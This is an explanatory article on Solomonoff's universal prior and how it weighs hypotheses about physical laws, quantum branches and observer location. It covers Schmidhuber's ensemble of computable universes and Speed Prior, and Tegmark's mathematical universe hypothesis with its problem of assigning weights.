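# Universal priors over possible universes and how a predictor weighs them when the laws of physics are uncertain

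## What a universal prior is and what it has to weigh

A universal prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence is considered. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and it gives a hypothesis less weight the longer its program is. Ray Solomonoff set out the idea in a report of November 1960, according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, an obituary by Gács and Vitányi, and developed it at length in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). Bayes's rule determines how the odds between hypotheses shift when evidence arrives, but a reasoner has to supply the starting odds, and Solomonoff wanted a general way to set them. Physicists and philosophers have since used his method and related ones to ask how much probability to give a universe with particular laws when nobody knows for certain which laws hold in ours.

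### What the predictor does not know

A predictor has a record of observations, coded as a string of 0s and 1s, and must give odds on the next symbol without knowing the laws behind the record. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any problem of inductive reasoning can take this form, so the restriction to strings is less limiting than it seems.

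A Geiger counter beside a weak radioactive source can keep a log, with a 1 for every second in which it clicked and a 0 for every second without a click. Someone reading the log may be unsure which physical laws produced it. The source might decay at a constant rate, the rate might drift over centuries, or a hidden mechanism might fix every click in a pattern that a clever enough physicist could work out.

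Now suppose quantum theory is right and the owner knows it. The theory still gives only a probability for a click in the next second. On the Everett interpretation, also known as many-worlds, every possible outcome occurs, each in its own nearly independent history, or branch. The owner then does not know which branch the next observation will belong to.

A universal prior also has to weigh locations within a universe. The universe may be so large that a distant second laboratory holds an identical log. In one of the laboratories, a technician is about to unplug the counter, but nothing in the log shows which one.

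In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), Srednicki and Hartle argue that the right physics could not, even in principle, determine our place in the universe. A theory of the universe's dynamics and quantum state gives probabilities for what the universe contains, which they call third-person probabilities. It does not specify which copy of the record is "us". First-person predictions, about what we will see next, need a further probability distribution over the copies, which they call the xerographic distribution. *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) explicitly assumes the simplest one, which gives every copy equal odds.

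So quantum theory gives probabilities for branches, but probabilities for places must come from elsewhere. Probabilities for laws are even harder to get, because any physical theory that supplied them would itself be one of the candidates. A universal prior is attractive because it would measure all three kinds of uncertainty in the same unit, bits of program length.

### Programs as hypotheses

The predictor first picks a reference machine, the universal computer on which it will measure the lengths of programs. A universal computer can imitate any other computer, given a suitable description of it as input. The usual choice is a monotone machine, which reads its input and writes its output in one direction only, never erases its output, and does its working on a separate tape.

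A program is a string of bits on the input tape. It counts as a hypothesis because running it produces a definite, possibly endless, sequence of symbols. If the output begins with the record x, the program fits the evidence, and the symbols it prints next are its forecast. The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A string of a thousand 9s has a short description, but a thousand random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves.

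The universal prior gives a program of n bits the weight 2^-n, so each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter derive this weight by treating all input strings of the same length as equally likely. For example, there are 32,768 strings of 15 bits. A 10-bit program leaves the last 5 bits free, so 32 of the strings run it. A 12-bit program is run by 8 of the strings, and a 15-bit program by only one. Treating inputs equally therefore favors short programs, although it seems like the opposite of a preference for simplicity. The weight 2^-n is also the probability of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

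Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, the maxim to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. That seems too strong, because the indifference is between the input strings of one particular machine. Someone who started from another machine, or from a loaded coin, would have no obvious reason to share it.

The probability of a record is the summed weight of the programs that produce it:

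M(x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p. A program is minimal if it ends at the last bit the machine has read when it finishes printing x. Without this condition, the sum would also count padded copies of each program.

The predicted probability that the symbol b follows the record x is then M(xb)/M(x), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs continuing with b. Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing anything more, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). One can rescale M into a true probability, but Hutter (2005) points out in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that no algorithm can then approach the rescaled values steadily from below, as one can for M itself.

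Even M cannot be computed exactly. A program that has run for a long time without printing anything may still print the record later, and no general procedure can determine whether it will. The best anyone can do is run more programs for longer, which gives a total that rises toward M.

### A small example

Suppose exactly three programs fit the record so far. The shortest predicts a click in the next second, and the other two predict silence.

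| Length of program | Weight | Forecast | Share before | Share after a silent second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | click | 78% | 0% |
| 12 bits | 1/4,096 | silence | 20% | 89% |
| 15 bits | 1/32,768 | silence | 2% | 11% |

The weights are in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1, so the predictor assigns a probability of 32/41 to a click. The counter then stays silent, which refutes the 10-bit program and leaves the other two at odds of 8 to 1.

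Those odds of 8 to 1 were there from the start. Evidence can rule out programs of this kind, but it never changes the ratio between two that survive. If the 12-bit and 15-bit programs agree about every future second, the odds between them will stay at 8 to 1, based only on the three-bit difference in their lengths. This matters when the programs stand for universes, because two universes can differ enormously and still give an observer the same record.

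The real sum contains infinitely many programs. For any record, some of them store it symbol by symbol, print it, and then print any continuation. If the record has little pattern, no program that produces it can be much shorter than these, but when a short program does exist, the copying programs carry very little weight.

### Laws with chance in them

The three programs above were deterministic, but radioactive decay, as far as anyone knows, is not. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that quantum mechanics is a problem for the claim that a computer can reproduce any physical process. They respond by giving the machine a source of random input. The monotone machine already allows for this. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) describes it as a machine that can repeatedly read another input symbol while it runs, with coin tosses supplying the symbols.

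Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, show how this works out in the sum. Every program that produces output divides in exactly one way into a code I(i), which picks out law number i, and a string p of further bits, which that law uses up as it runs. The weight of the whole program is the weight of the code times the weight of p. For a fixed law, adding up the weights of all the strings p that lead to the record x gives the probability of x under that law, λ_i(x). The prior therefore becomes

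M(x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(I(i)) · λ_i(x), over all laws i,

which is a weighted average of the probabilities that the different laws assign to the record.

A law under which a fair coin decides whether there is a click each second might take 10 bits to encode. The machine then reads one random bit for each second and copies it to the output, so producing a particular 20-second record requires 20 more bits that match it exactly. The full program is 30 bits long and has weight 2^-30, which is the product of 2^-10 for the law and 2^-20, the probability that the random bits match the record.

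The machine can also handle uneven odds. If a click has a probability of one quarter, the machine can read two bits each second and print a 1 only when both are 1s. A click then counts as two bits. Silence follows from any of the other three pairs, which together have a weight of 3/4, so it counts as less than half a bit. In general, an outcome of probability q counts as log2(1/q) bits. A hypothesis can thus account for a record by using a longer law or by leaving more to chance, and each extra bit of either halves the weight.

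Wood and colleagues also prove that the sum over programs and the weighted average over laws define exactly the same set of priors. Earlier work had established that the two agree up to constant factors. A predictor can therefore treat a deterministic world with an unknown input the same way as a world with real chance in it, and postpone the question of whether the world is fundamentally random.

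A law counts here only if some program can approximate its probabilities from below. A universe whose laws don't meet this condition receives no weight.

### What the theorems guarantee

The basic property of M is dominance. For every record x and every computable hypothesis ρ,

M(x) ≥ 2^-K(ρ) · ρ(x),

up to a constant factor. In words, whichever computable hypothesis turns out to be right, M gave the record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that this hypothesis gave it. The proof is short once M is an average over laws, because ρ is one of the terms and the other terms cannot be negative. The fraction may look hopeless. For a law with a description of 100 bits it is 2^-100. But it does not shrink as the record grows. If the true law gives a record of a million symbols the probability 2^-500,000, then M gives it at least about 2^-500,100, and a shortfall of 100 bits over a million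 predictions is very little.

Hutter proves that a prior cannot dominate all the computable probability laws if a machine can calculate its values to any desired precision. Any predictor that can run must therefore use a prior that fails to dominate at least one of these laws. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) adds that computable approximations do not always converge with one another, which weakens the usual reassurance that the starting choices stop mattering with more data.

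The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin published in 1974, ties probability to simplicity. It concerns the probability that the reference machine, fed coin flips, prints a particular finite object and halts. *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitányi, 2007) gives this probability as 2^-K, up to a constant factor, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the object. The probability cannot be smaller than 2^-K, since the shortest program alone contributes that much. The harder part is that the infinitely many longer programs add at most a constant multiple of 2^-K. An object with no short description therefore cannot be probable, however many long descriptions it has.

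For growing records, the match between 2^-K(x) and M(x) is looser, and the gap in the exponent can grow like the logarithm of the record's length. Hutter therefore warns against substituting 2^-K(x) for M(x) when predicting one symbol at a time.

Everything so far depends on the reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence. If one machine prints x from a program of K bits, a second machine can run the same program with an interpreter for the first machine placed in front of it. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on x, so description lengths on the two machines differ by at most a constant, and weights by at most a constant factor. The theorem doesn't limit the size of the constant, and 5 bits would be enough to reverse the order of the three programs in the table.

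The bound on its errors matters most to a predictor, and the deterministic case shows where that bound comes from. If a law written as a program of K bits generates the whole sequence, M never gives the record a probability below 2^-K. That probability is the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to each symbol as it arrived. Too many bad predictions would push the product below 2^-K, so their number is limited. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the probability withheld from the correct symbols, added up over all time, is at most K ln 2, or about 0.69 for each bit of the law. For a 100-bit law, the total is at most about 69, however long the sequence runs.

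When the true law μ contains chance, there is no correct symbol to give full probability to, and the fair comparison is with a predictor who knows μ. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that for binary records the expected squared difference between the two predictors' probabilities, summed over all time, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) + a constant.

For a law of 100 bits the leading term is about 35. Leaving the constant aside, the ignorant predictor will be off by ten percentage points or more at most about 3,500 times on average, however long the record runs. The only assumption about the world is that μ is computable. Much of the prior's appeal comes from getting such a strong result from so little input.

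The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so a predictor that has done well for a century may still do badly next week. Rathmanner and Hutter work through the case of an unbroken run of n 1s. The hypothesis "n ones, then a zero" has a description about as long as that of the number n, so the predictor gives a 0 at that point a probability of roughly 2^-K(n). Because one million has a shorter description than 982,093, the predictor gives a 0 a slightly higher probability after exactly a million 1s than after 982,093 of them, although both probabilities are tiny. This seemingly absurd result follows from giving some weight to every law, including laws that hold until a certain date and then change. The prior gives such a law less weight the more bits it takes to state the date.

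### Amplitudes, branches and the Born rule

Quantum theory describes a physical system by its quantum state, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible configuration of the system. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex, so they can cancel. Suppose a particle can reach a certain spot by two routes, one with an amplitude of 0.5 and the other with −0.5. The amplitudes sum to zero, so the particle never arrives there, although it sometimes would if only one route were open.

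Cancellation stops being noticeable when something like a measurement happens. A click of the Geiger counter leaves traces in the counter, the surrounding air, the log and the memory of whoever reads it. The part of the quantum state that contains a click then differs from the part that contains silence in the states of a vast number of particles, so for all practical purposes the two parts never affect each other again. Physicists call this decoherence. Each part is a branch with its own nearly independent history from then on.

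A branch's weight is the squared size of its amplitude. If the amplitude is 0.6 for a click and 0.8 for silence, the branch weights are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1. Weights multiply along a history. With the same amplitudes in the following second, the branch with two clicks in a row has a weight of 0.36 × 0.36, or about 0.13. The probability of observing an outcome in an experiment equals its branch weight, a relation called the Born rule after the physicist Max Born.

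Textbook quantum mechanics usually adds that a measurement collapses the state to one outcome, with the probability of each outcome given by the Born rule. The Everett interpretation leaves out the collapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) describes it as a view in which every outcome of a quantum experiment occurs, each in a different world, and physics has no fundamental randomness.

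It is then unclear what a probability of 36 per cent could mean, since the click and the silence both happen. Counting the two branches would suggest even odds, which do not match experiments. Carroll, in *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared*, calls the Born rule the trickiest thing to extract from Everett's formalism. He and Charles Sebens try to derive it by starting from the moment after the branches have separated but before the observer has seen the result. At that moment the observer could know the entire quantum state and still not know which branch they are on, so the uncertainty about branches seems much more like the uncertainty about place than like ordinary chance.

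## Schmidhuber's ensemble of all computable universes

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, applied Solomonoff's method to whole universes in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997). Each program represents a universe, rather than a hypothesis about a record as it did for Solomonoff, and Schmidhuber supposes that every program actually runs.

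### Running every program

Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" whose computer runs all possible universes, where "possible" means computable. He assumes that time in each universe advances in discrete steps and that a finite number of bits describes the universe's state at each step. The computer prints 0s, 1s and commas. Schmidhuber reads the symbols before the first comma as the universe's first state, its big bang, and those between the first and second commas as the next state. Nearly any output counts as a universe on this reading, even an endless row of commas.

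Standard physics doesn't meet these assumptions as it stands, because it uses continuous time and amplitudes with infinitely many digits. Schmidhuber later replied that physicists have only manipulated finite strings of symbols, and that there is no evidence the world needs anything more.

The computer alternates between programs, because if it ran them one after another, the first program that never stopped would block all the rest. The first program gets every second step, the second program gets every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. Program number k therefore gets one step in 2^k, and the computer eventually reaches every moment of every computable universe. If program 20 needs a million instructions to reach some event, the computer gets there after about a trillion steps. The inhabitants can't notice the delay, because their clocks are part of what the program computes.

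### Why all universes are cheaper than one

Schmidhuber then argues that computing all these universes usually takes a shorter program than computing just one of them, ignoring computing time. The program that lists and interleaves all the others is very short. A program for one arbitrarily chosen universe is usually very long, because there are far fewer short programs than histories. With three symbols there are 3^n possible histories of n symbols, but fewer than 3^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 symbols, so fewer than one history in 59,000 has a program that saves more than ten symbols. Almost every history is therefore incompressible, meaning that no program for it is much shorter than the history itself. Similarly, a few lines of code can list every thousand-digit number, but it takes about a thousand digits to specify almost any particular one.

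The argument depends on the word "arbitrarily". A universe with simple laws, a simple beginning and no noise might have a program as short as the one that runs all computable universes. The ensemble's program is clearly shorter only if our universe contains a lot of incompressible detail.

Quantum noise would supply that detail. Schmidhuber treats the evolution of the quantum state as a short formula, but a program for a single history must also specify the outcome of each measurement, using fewer bits for more likely outcomes. The Geiger counter's branch weights are 0.36 for a click and 0.64 for a silent second, so a click takes 1.47 bits to specify and a silent second takes 0.64, for an average of 0.94 bits per second. A year's log from one counter adds about 30 million bits to the program for that history. The program that runs every computable universe doesn't need those bits, because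 it produces every possible log.

Schmidhuber presents Everett's many worlds as a by-product of this setup. Different programs give identical output up to some moment, then diverge when they introduce different noise, so no universe really splits.

The argument is incomplete if the universe is infinite. An endless history with incompressible noise has no finite program, so by the paper's definition it is not a possible universe. The ensemble contains every finite beginning of that history, each produced by some program, but not the whole history.

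### Which output is ours?

A program that lists all strings of 0s and 1s in order of length is also very short, and every finite history appears somewhere in its output. It predicts nothing, because every false history appears there too. The program that runs all universes has the same problem. To predict the next click, an observer needs information specifying which of the running programs is theirs, and a program's number in the list is about as long as the program itself. If a history contains 30 million bits of noise, describing the whole ensemble instead saves those bits, but the pointer to that history adds them back.

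In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber acknowledges a case of this involving Omega, which Gregory Chaitin defined as the probability that a machine fed with coin tosses will halt. Running every program prints the opening digits of Omega fairly soon, but there is no fast way to tell them apart from the other strings printed along the way.

The 1997 paper gets its predictions from weights on the individual programs. It defines the prior probability of a history s as

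P(s) = Σ (1/3)^ℓ(p), over all halting programs p that print exactly s.

The base is 3 because the programs use three symbols. By the coding theorem, the shortest programs contribute most of the sum. Our history so far looks very regular. For example, electrons all behave alike, and dropped bread falls to the floor. A long program could have printed such an orderly beginning by chance, but long programs carry little weight. Schmidhuber concludes that the program behind our world is probably short, and that we may hope for a regular future.

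Schmidhuber argues that learning is possible only in a regular universe, so any creature that learns will find regularity in its past. That alone gives it no reason to expect the regularity to continue. The prior does give it a reason, though a weaker one than the count of programs suggests. A program needs about 1,000 extra bits to produce any particular lawless future of 1,000 bits, but there are 2^1000 such futures. Their combined weight is roughly that of one short program that follows the laws up to a certain date and then copies random input. Only the length of the extra instruction reduces that program's weight, as with any law that changes on a set date.

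So the weights can yield predictions, but calculating them doesn't require the short program that runs everything. A predictor who thought only one universe was real, and the rest merely possible, would arrive at the same odds. Schmidhuber's later paper gives a reason for keeping the ensemble anyway. Drawing a single universe at random from the prior would require a source of randomness, and a random string has no compact explanation. Running every program on every input removes the need for a draw.

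It also removes the obvious meaning of the weights, since every program now runs. One could instead weight each universe by how often it is computed. In a 2012 talk, *In the beginning was the code*, Schmidhuber says that most of the universes computed so far that contain you will come from one of the shortest and fastest programs that compute you. But this depends on how the schedule divides steps among programs. In a list of binary programs ordered by length, a 10-bit program is number 1,024 or later, so the 1997 schedule gives it at most one step in 2^1024. In phase i of Schmidhuber's later schedule, FAST, every program of length ℓ up to i runs for 2^(i−ℓ) instructions, so a 10-bit program gets about one step in 20,000 in phase 20. Both schedules run every program, so the fact that every program runs doesn't determine the weights. Schmidhuber prefers FAST because it is more efficient, but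 this assumes that the programmer would choose an efficient schedule.

The requirement that a program print exactly s is also a problem, because no observer has the complete history of a universe to compare with the output. An observer knows only a few observations made from somewhere inside. The 2000 paper therefore assigns each universe that contains the observer a probability proportional to the universe's prior weight. But the list of programs includes the one that runs every program, which is very short and whose output contains every computable observer. Unless it is excluded, it will outweigh any longer program for a single lawful universe, and the observer again won't know which output is theirs. Later theories try to repair this by also reducing the weight according to how much information is needed to locate the observer within the output.

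### Universes that no ordinary program can print

The machines in Solomonoff's theory can never change a symbol once they have printed it. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* considers what a finite program can describe on a machine that can correct its output. Schmidhuber calls a universe formally describable if the output of some finite program converges to that universe's history, with each symbol changing only finitely many times. The program may run forever, and there may be no way to tell when a given symbol has changed for the last time.

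Schmidhuber gives an example in which a universe's noise depends on the halting problem. The nth noisy event is 1 if the nth program in a fixed list halts and 0 if it runs forever. No ordinary program can print these outcomes in order, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts, as Alan Turing proved. A machine that can revise its earlier output can start with a 0 in every place and change the nth symbol to 1 if the nth program halts. The universe's inhabitants might see only noise, although a short program determines every event.

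Schmidhuber distinguishes general machines, which can make any correction to their output, from enumerable output machines, which can only make corrections that move the output later in alphabetical order, such as changing a 0 to a 1. More freedom to correct output allows shorter descriptions. The first n bits of Omega take about n bits to describe on a monotone machine, but only on the order of log n bits on an enumerable output machine. Some strings that have no short description on an enumerable output machine have one on a general machine.

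Each class comes with its own prior. For enumerable output machines, the probability of a universe whose shortest description has K bits lies between 2^-K and a constant times 2^-K · K², so a universe with only long descriptions is improbable here too. For general machines, the prior is not formally describable, and no procedure can determine, even in the limit, whether a given output will ever stop changing. Schmidhuber says that anyone who doubts that such priors exist may discard this option. The paper also includes Hutter's proof that no prior that a machine can approximate dominates all the others, so widening the class never leads to a natural final choice.

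These priors make each complex universe improbable, but not complex universes as a group. A short program that keeps copying its random input gives all its weight to universes that are almost all incompressible. Schmidhuber concedes that this justifies Occam's razor only in part, and that an observer has a real chance of living in one of the most complex universes compatible with their existence. He adds that even if a short program of this wider kind runs our world, we may have no effective way of finding it.

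### A prior that charges for time

In 1997 Schmidhuber described a Great Programmer who did not worry about computing time, but by 2000 he thought the Programmer should take it into account. The universal prior ignores running time, and Schmidhuber (2002) objects that it assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He proposes that the total probability of everything that cannot be computed within time t should be inversely proportional to t.

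The Speed Prior puts this into practice using the phases of FAST:

S(x) = Σ 2^-i · Σ 2^-ℓ(p).

The first sum runs over the phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the second runs over the programs p whose output begins with x in phase i. If a 10-bit program takes 1,000 steps to print x, it first succeeds in phase 20, the first phase in which it gets 2^10 (1,024) instructions. Each phase counts half as much as the one before, so slow programs contribute little.

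Coin tosses give the same prior. If a coin first lands heads on toss i, the machine is allowed 2^i steps. Whenever the machine needs an input bit, another toss supplies it and the remaining time is halved. S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that the speed prior S(x) equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of 2^(-2ℓ(p))/t over all programs p for x, where ℓ(p) is the program's length and t is its running time. The length counts twice because each input bit has to be guessed and also halves the time the program is allowed. The paper proposes a variant in which the length counts only once and proves that it also satisfies Schmidhuber's condition on slow computations.

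The difference between the two matters a great deal for noise. Suppose a law of L bits uses N random bits. It then has 2^N possible histories, each with a program of L + N bits. The last column shows the sum of their weights.

| Prior | Weight of an n-bit program that runs for t steps | Combined weight of all histories with N random bits |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2^-n | 2^-L |
| Speed Prior | 2^(-2n)/t | 2^-(2L+N)/t |
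| Variant by Filan and colleagues | 2^-n/t | 2^-L/t |

Noisy histories each have a small weight under the universal prior, but there are exactly enough of them to compensate. With the Speed Prior, their number no longer makes up for their small weights, and every extra random bit halves the combined weight of the truly random worlds.

A world's noise could instead come from a pseudorandom generator, a short deterministic program whose output looks random. If the generator takes 500 bits and running times are similar, the Speed Prior gives this world a weight of about 2^-(2L+1,000)/t, which exceeds the combined weight of the truly random worlds once N passes 1,000. At 0.94 bits per second, the Geiger counter reaches that point in about 18 minutes. The other two priors initially favor true chance by a factor of 2^500, and only a match between the record and the generator's output could reverse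 that.

Schmidhuber's prediction of pseudorandomness therefore depends on counting the program's length twice. Penalizing computing time is not enough, since the variant does that too but favors true chance. The prediction is also close to a premise of the theory. In *The New AI* (2003), Schmidhuber says he assumes the data come from a deterministic computation, whereas Solomonoff assumed only that their probabilities were computable.

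The double counting may also harm prediction if the noise is real. Filan and colleagues prove that the Speed Prior makes only logarithmically many errors on a deterministic sequence that some program can compute in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the sequence's length). They found no useful bound for sequences that involve chance, and they suspect that no bound of the same kind holds. But with their variant of the prior, if a polynomial-time procedure can estimate the true probabilities, the expected extra loss over n predictions, compared with predicting from the true probabilities, grows no faster than √(n log n).

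Unlike the universal prior, both speed priors can be computed to any accuracy, but the known general methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's and doubly exponential time for the variant. Filan and colleagues also prove that polynomial time is never enough for all inputs. If it were, a program could quickly compute a sequence that always continues with the symbol that is less likely under the prior. The predictor would then be wrong every time, contradicting the theorems, which allow only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence.

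### Is quantum randomness pseudorandom?

Schmidhuber predicts that anything that looks random in our world comes from a short, fast program that nobody has discovered yet. The timing of a neutron's decay should follow a pattern, possibly one that links it to the decay of distant neutrons. The correlated outcomes of measurements on widely separated entangled particles should also show hidden regularities.

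No one has found such a generator. In 2003 Schmidhuber suggested that this might be mainly because few people had looked. Standard statistical tests can't settle whether one exists, because a good generator's output passes them. He points out that the second billion bits of π look highly random, although a very short program computes them.

Bell's inequality limits how strongly separated particles can be correlated if local causes fix the outcomes and the choice of measurement is independent of those causes. Experiments have exceeded this limit, including experiments in 2015 that closed the main technical loopholes. This counts against a separate generator hidden in each particle. But Schmidhuber expects a nonlocal pattern, and he argues that Bell's inequality provides no evidence against a deterministically computed universe. A program that computes the whole universe would also compute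 the experimenters' choices of measurement, so the independence assumption could fail too. Experiments that use Bell violations to certify random numbers need a similar assumption, so they can't rule out his hypothesis either.

A direct search would try candidate generators in order of length and running time. FAST needs up to 2^(k+1) steps to generate every string that has a program whose length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most k. Schmidhuber cites a physical limit of about 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of computer. At that limit, a one-kilogram machine would need about a century to complete the roughly 3 × 10^60 steps for k = 200. He describes the prediction as "verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable" within any period fixed in advance. Researchers can rule out particular generators, but a failed search always leaves longer or slower ones untested.

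Two of his other predictions are more specific about what we should observe. The first is that the universe will last 2^n times as long as it already has with probability at most 2^-n, provided that later moments take about as much computing as earlier ones. The chance that it reaches a thousand times its present age is then at most about one in a thousand, but nobody can check that. The second is that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because the computation behind our universe would need exponentially growing resources to run them. This prediction is much easier to test, and a large quantum computer that worked reliably would be strong evidence against the Speed Prior.

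## Tegmark's mathematical universe and its missing weights

Schmidhuber's ensemble contains only universes that a finite program can describe. The physicist Max Tegmark proposed a different ensemble in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* (1998). His single postulate is that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. He counts a structure as existing mathematically if it is free from contradiction. Some structures are complex enough to contain parts that think, and these parts experience their structure as a real world, just as we do.

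Tegmark reaches the postulate by elimination. If the physical world is completely mathematical, either all mathematical structures exist physically, or only some do, or none do. Our existence rules out "none". Anyone who answers "some" has to explain why there is a world whose protons are 1,836 times as heavy as its electrons, but no similar world with a ratio of 1,996. The answer "all" avoids that question. *The non-unique Universe* (2009) classes the trouble with "some" as a problem of contingency. Philosophers call a fact contingent if it is true but did not have to be.

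### The four levels

Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, sorts the universes that physicists have discussed into four levels.

| Level | What it contains | What differs from our universe |
|---|---|---|
| I | Regions of our own space too distant for us to see | Starting conditions |
| II | Other bubbles of space left by inflation, a rapid early stretching of space | Physical constants, kinds of particle, number of dimensions |
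| III | Other branches of the quantum state | Outcomes of quantum events |
| IV | Other mathematical structures | The fundamental equations |

If space is infinite and matter fills it evenly enough, Level I already contains an exact copy of you, which Tegmark estimates is roughly 10^(10^29) meters away. The first three levels belong to one mathematical structure and share its fundamental equations. Separate structures at Level IV have no relations to one another, so the distance between them is undefined and nothing can pass from one to another.

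For a predictor, Levels I and III correspond to uncertainty about place and branch, and Level IV to uncertainty about the laws. As with Schmidhuber's ensemble, a larger collection can take fewer bits to describe. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), Tegmark estimates about 1,000 bits for Level I, perhaps 100 for Level II, and none for Level IV, because "everything" leaves no options to specify. A full description of the region we can see might take 10^100 bits. Nearly all of them would only identify the region, but a prediction still requires them.

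### From an external reality to a mathematical structure

By 2007 Tegmark had an argument that the world is mathematical. It starts from his external reality hypothesis, that there is a physical reality completely independent of humans. A complete description of that reality would have to make sense to aliens or future computers that share none of our concepts. It couldn't rely on words such as "particle" or "observation", which carry meaning from human experience. Tegmark calls this meaning baggage. Without it, only entities with no features of their own and the relations between them remain, which is how Tegmark defines a mathematical structure.

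Tegmark's simplest example of a mathematical structure has two elements, 0 and 1, with the rules 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Someone could instead call the elements "even" and "odd" and say that odd and odd make even. The labels differ but the relations are the same, so mathematicians call the two structures isomorphic. Tegmark holds that isomorphic structures are the same structure, so if a mathematical structure matches external reality in every relation, external reality is that structure. This conclusion is the mathematical universe hypothesis.

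A mathematical structure never changes, so Tegmark compares it to a whole videotape, whose frames we experience one after another. In his account, chance can only be an observer's ignorance of their own position in an ensemble. If a quantum device prints 0s and 1s with equal odds, and every outcome occurs in some branch, almost all the observers will see a sequence that passes the standard tests of randomness, without the hidden generator that Schmidhuber expects. However, "almost all" assumes a measure over the branches. Tegmark says that a convincing demonstration of true randomness in the laws themselves would refute his hypothesis.

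Solipsists reject the premise, and so may physicists who hold that there is no reality without observation. The more common objection is to inferring that a mathematical structure is the universe because it matches the universe perfectly. In *On Math, Matter and Mind* (2005), a three-way debate between Piet Hut, Mark Alford and Tegmark, Hut calls this inference a category mistake. He says that a particular chair exists, as distinct from chairs in general, but that he has never come across a particular triangle that exists in that way. Tegmark replies that the whole universe is the structure and the chair is a part of it. He adds that any property of the universe that mathematics left out would have no observable effects.

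This reply shows that physics could do without the further property, but does not show that there isn't one. Someone who thinks a structure lacks physical existence itself can agree that physical existence would add nothing to the structure's description.

Alford doubts that there is a settled mathematics that the world could be made of. The discovery of irrational numbers, Russell's paradox and Gödel's theorems each changed what mathematicians thought their subject was, and he sees no reason to expect such changes to end. Tegmark answers that logicians already have a rigorous definition of a mathematical structure, and that the integers are well defined even though nobody has ever used most of them.

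More recent work has reopened both questions. *On Conway's Numbers and Games, the Von Neumann Universe* (2025) finds Tegmark's definition of a structure unsatisfactory and suggests alternatives. One is to define a structure as a pure set, a set whose members, their members, and so on are all sets. Physical reality would then be the von Neumann universe, the totality of such sets. This might make the hypothesis more precise, but it would make probabilities harder to assign, because standard probability theory starts from a set of possibilities and the totality of pure sets is too large to be a set. *Fundamental physics asks philosophers new questions* (2025) treats Tegmark's claim that physical reality is a mathematical structure as one possible account of what a final theory would be. On another account, the final theory would be a new kind of object, neither physical nor mathematical, which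 separates into a physical world and our usual models of it only at low energies.

Tegmark must also get from "our universe is a structure" to "every structure is a universe". The argument from isomorphism identifies a physical universe with the structure that matches it, so it doesn't apply to a structure that no physical universe matches. In 2005 Tegmark listed the existence of all structures as a separate assumption. By 2007 he regarded it as unavoidable, because if reality is a structure, nothing else could make one structure physical and another not. A critic who denies that reality is a structure can reject this reasoning too, which leaves only the argument from contingency to support Level IV.

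### Why the hypothesis needs weights

The 1998 paper makes two predictions. The structure we live in should be the most generic one that fits our observations, and our observations should be the most generic ones that fit our existence. "Generic" means nothing until someone says how to count. Tegmark gives every case equal weight. If Y is what an observer has perceived so far and X is a possible next perception, then, leaving aside observers who branch,

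P(X|Y) ∝ Σ P(X|i, j, t + Δt) · P(Y|i, j, t),

where the sum runs over all structures i, all observers j in them and all moments t. Each probability on the right is either 1 or 0, because a location fully determines what the observer there perceives. The formula therefore counts the cases in which Y comes first and X follows. If 30 cases fit the Geiger counter's log and 10 of them continue with a click, the probability of a click is one third.

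Counting cases does not work when there are infinitely many. Schmidhuber objects that infinitely many structures cannot all have the same nonzero probability. If each had a probability of one in a million, the first million and one would already add up to more than 1. If each had a probability of zero, even an infinite list of them would add up to zero.

One could instead list the structures in some order and track the fraction that contain a click as the list grows. To see the problem with this, let each whole number stand for a structure that fits the log, and let the even numbers be the structures in which the counter clicks next.

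| Order of listing | First twelve entries | Even numbers so far | Fraction in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| By size | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 6 | 1/2 |
| Two odd, one even | 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, 13, 15, 8 | 4 | 1/3 |

Both lists contain every whole number exactly once, so they describe the same ensemble. But the probability of a click is 1/2 in one order and 1/3 in the other, and other orders would give any value from 0 to 1. Whole numbers at least have a familiar order, whereas structures could be ordered by number of elements, number of relations or length of definition, and the hypothesis gives no reason to prefer one of these.

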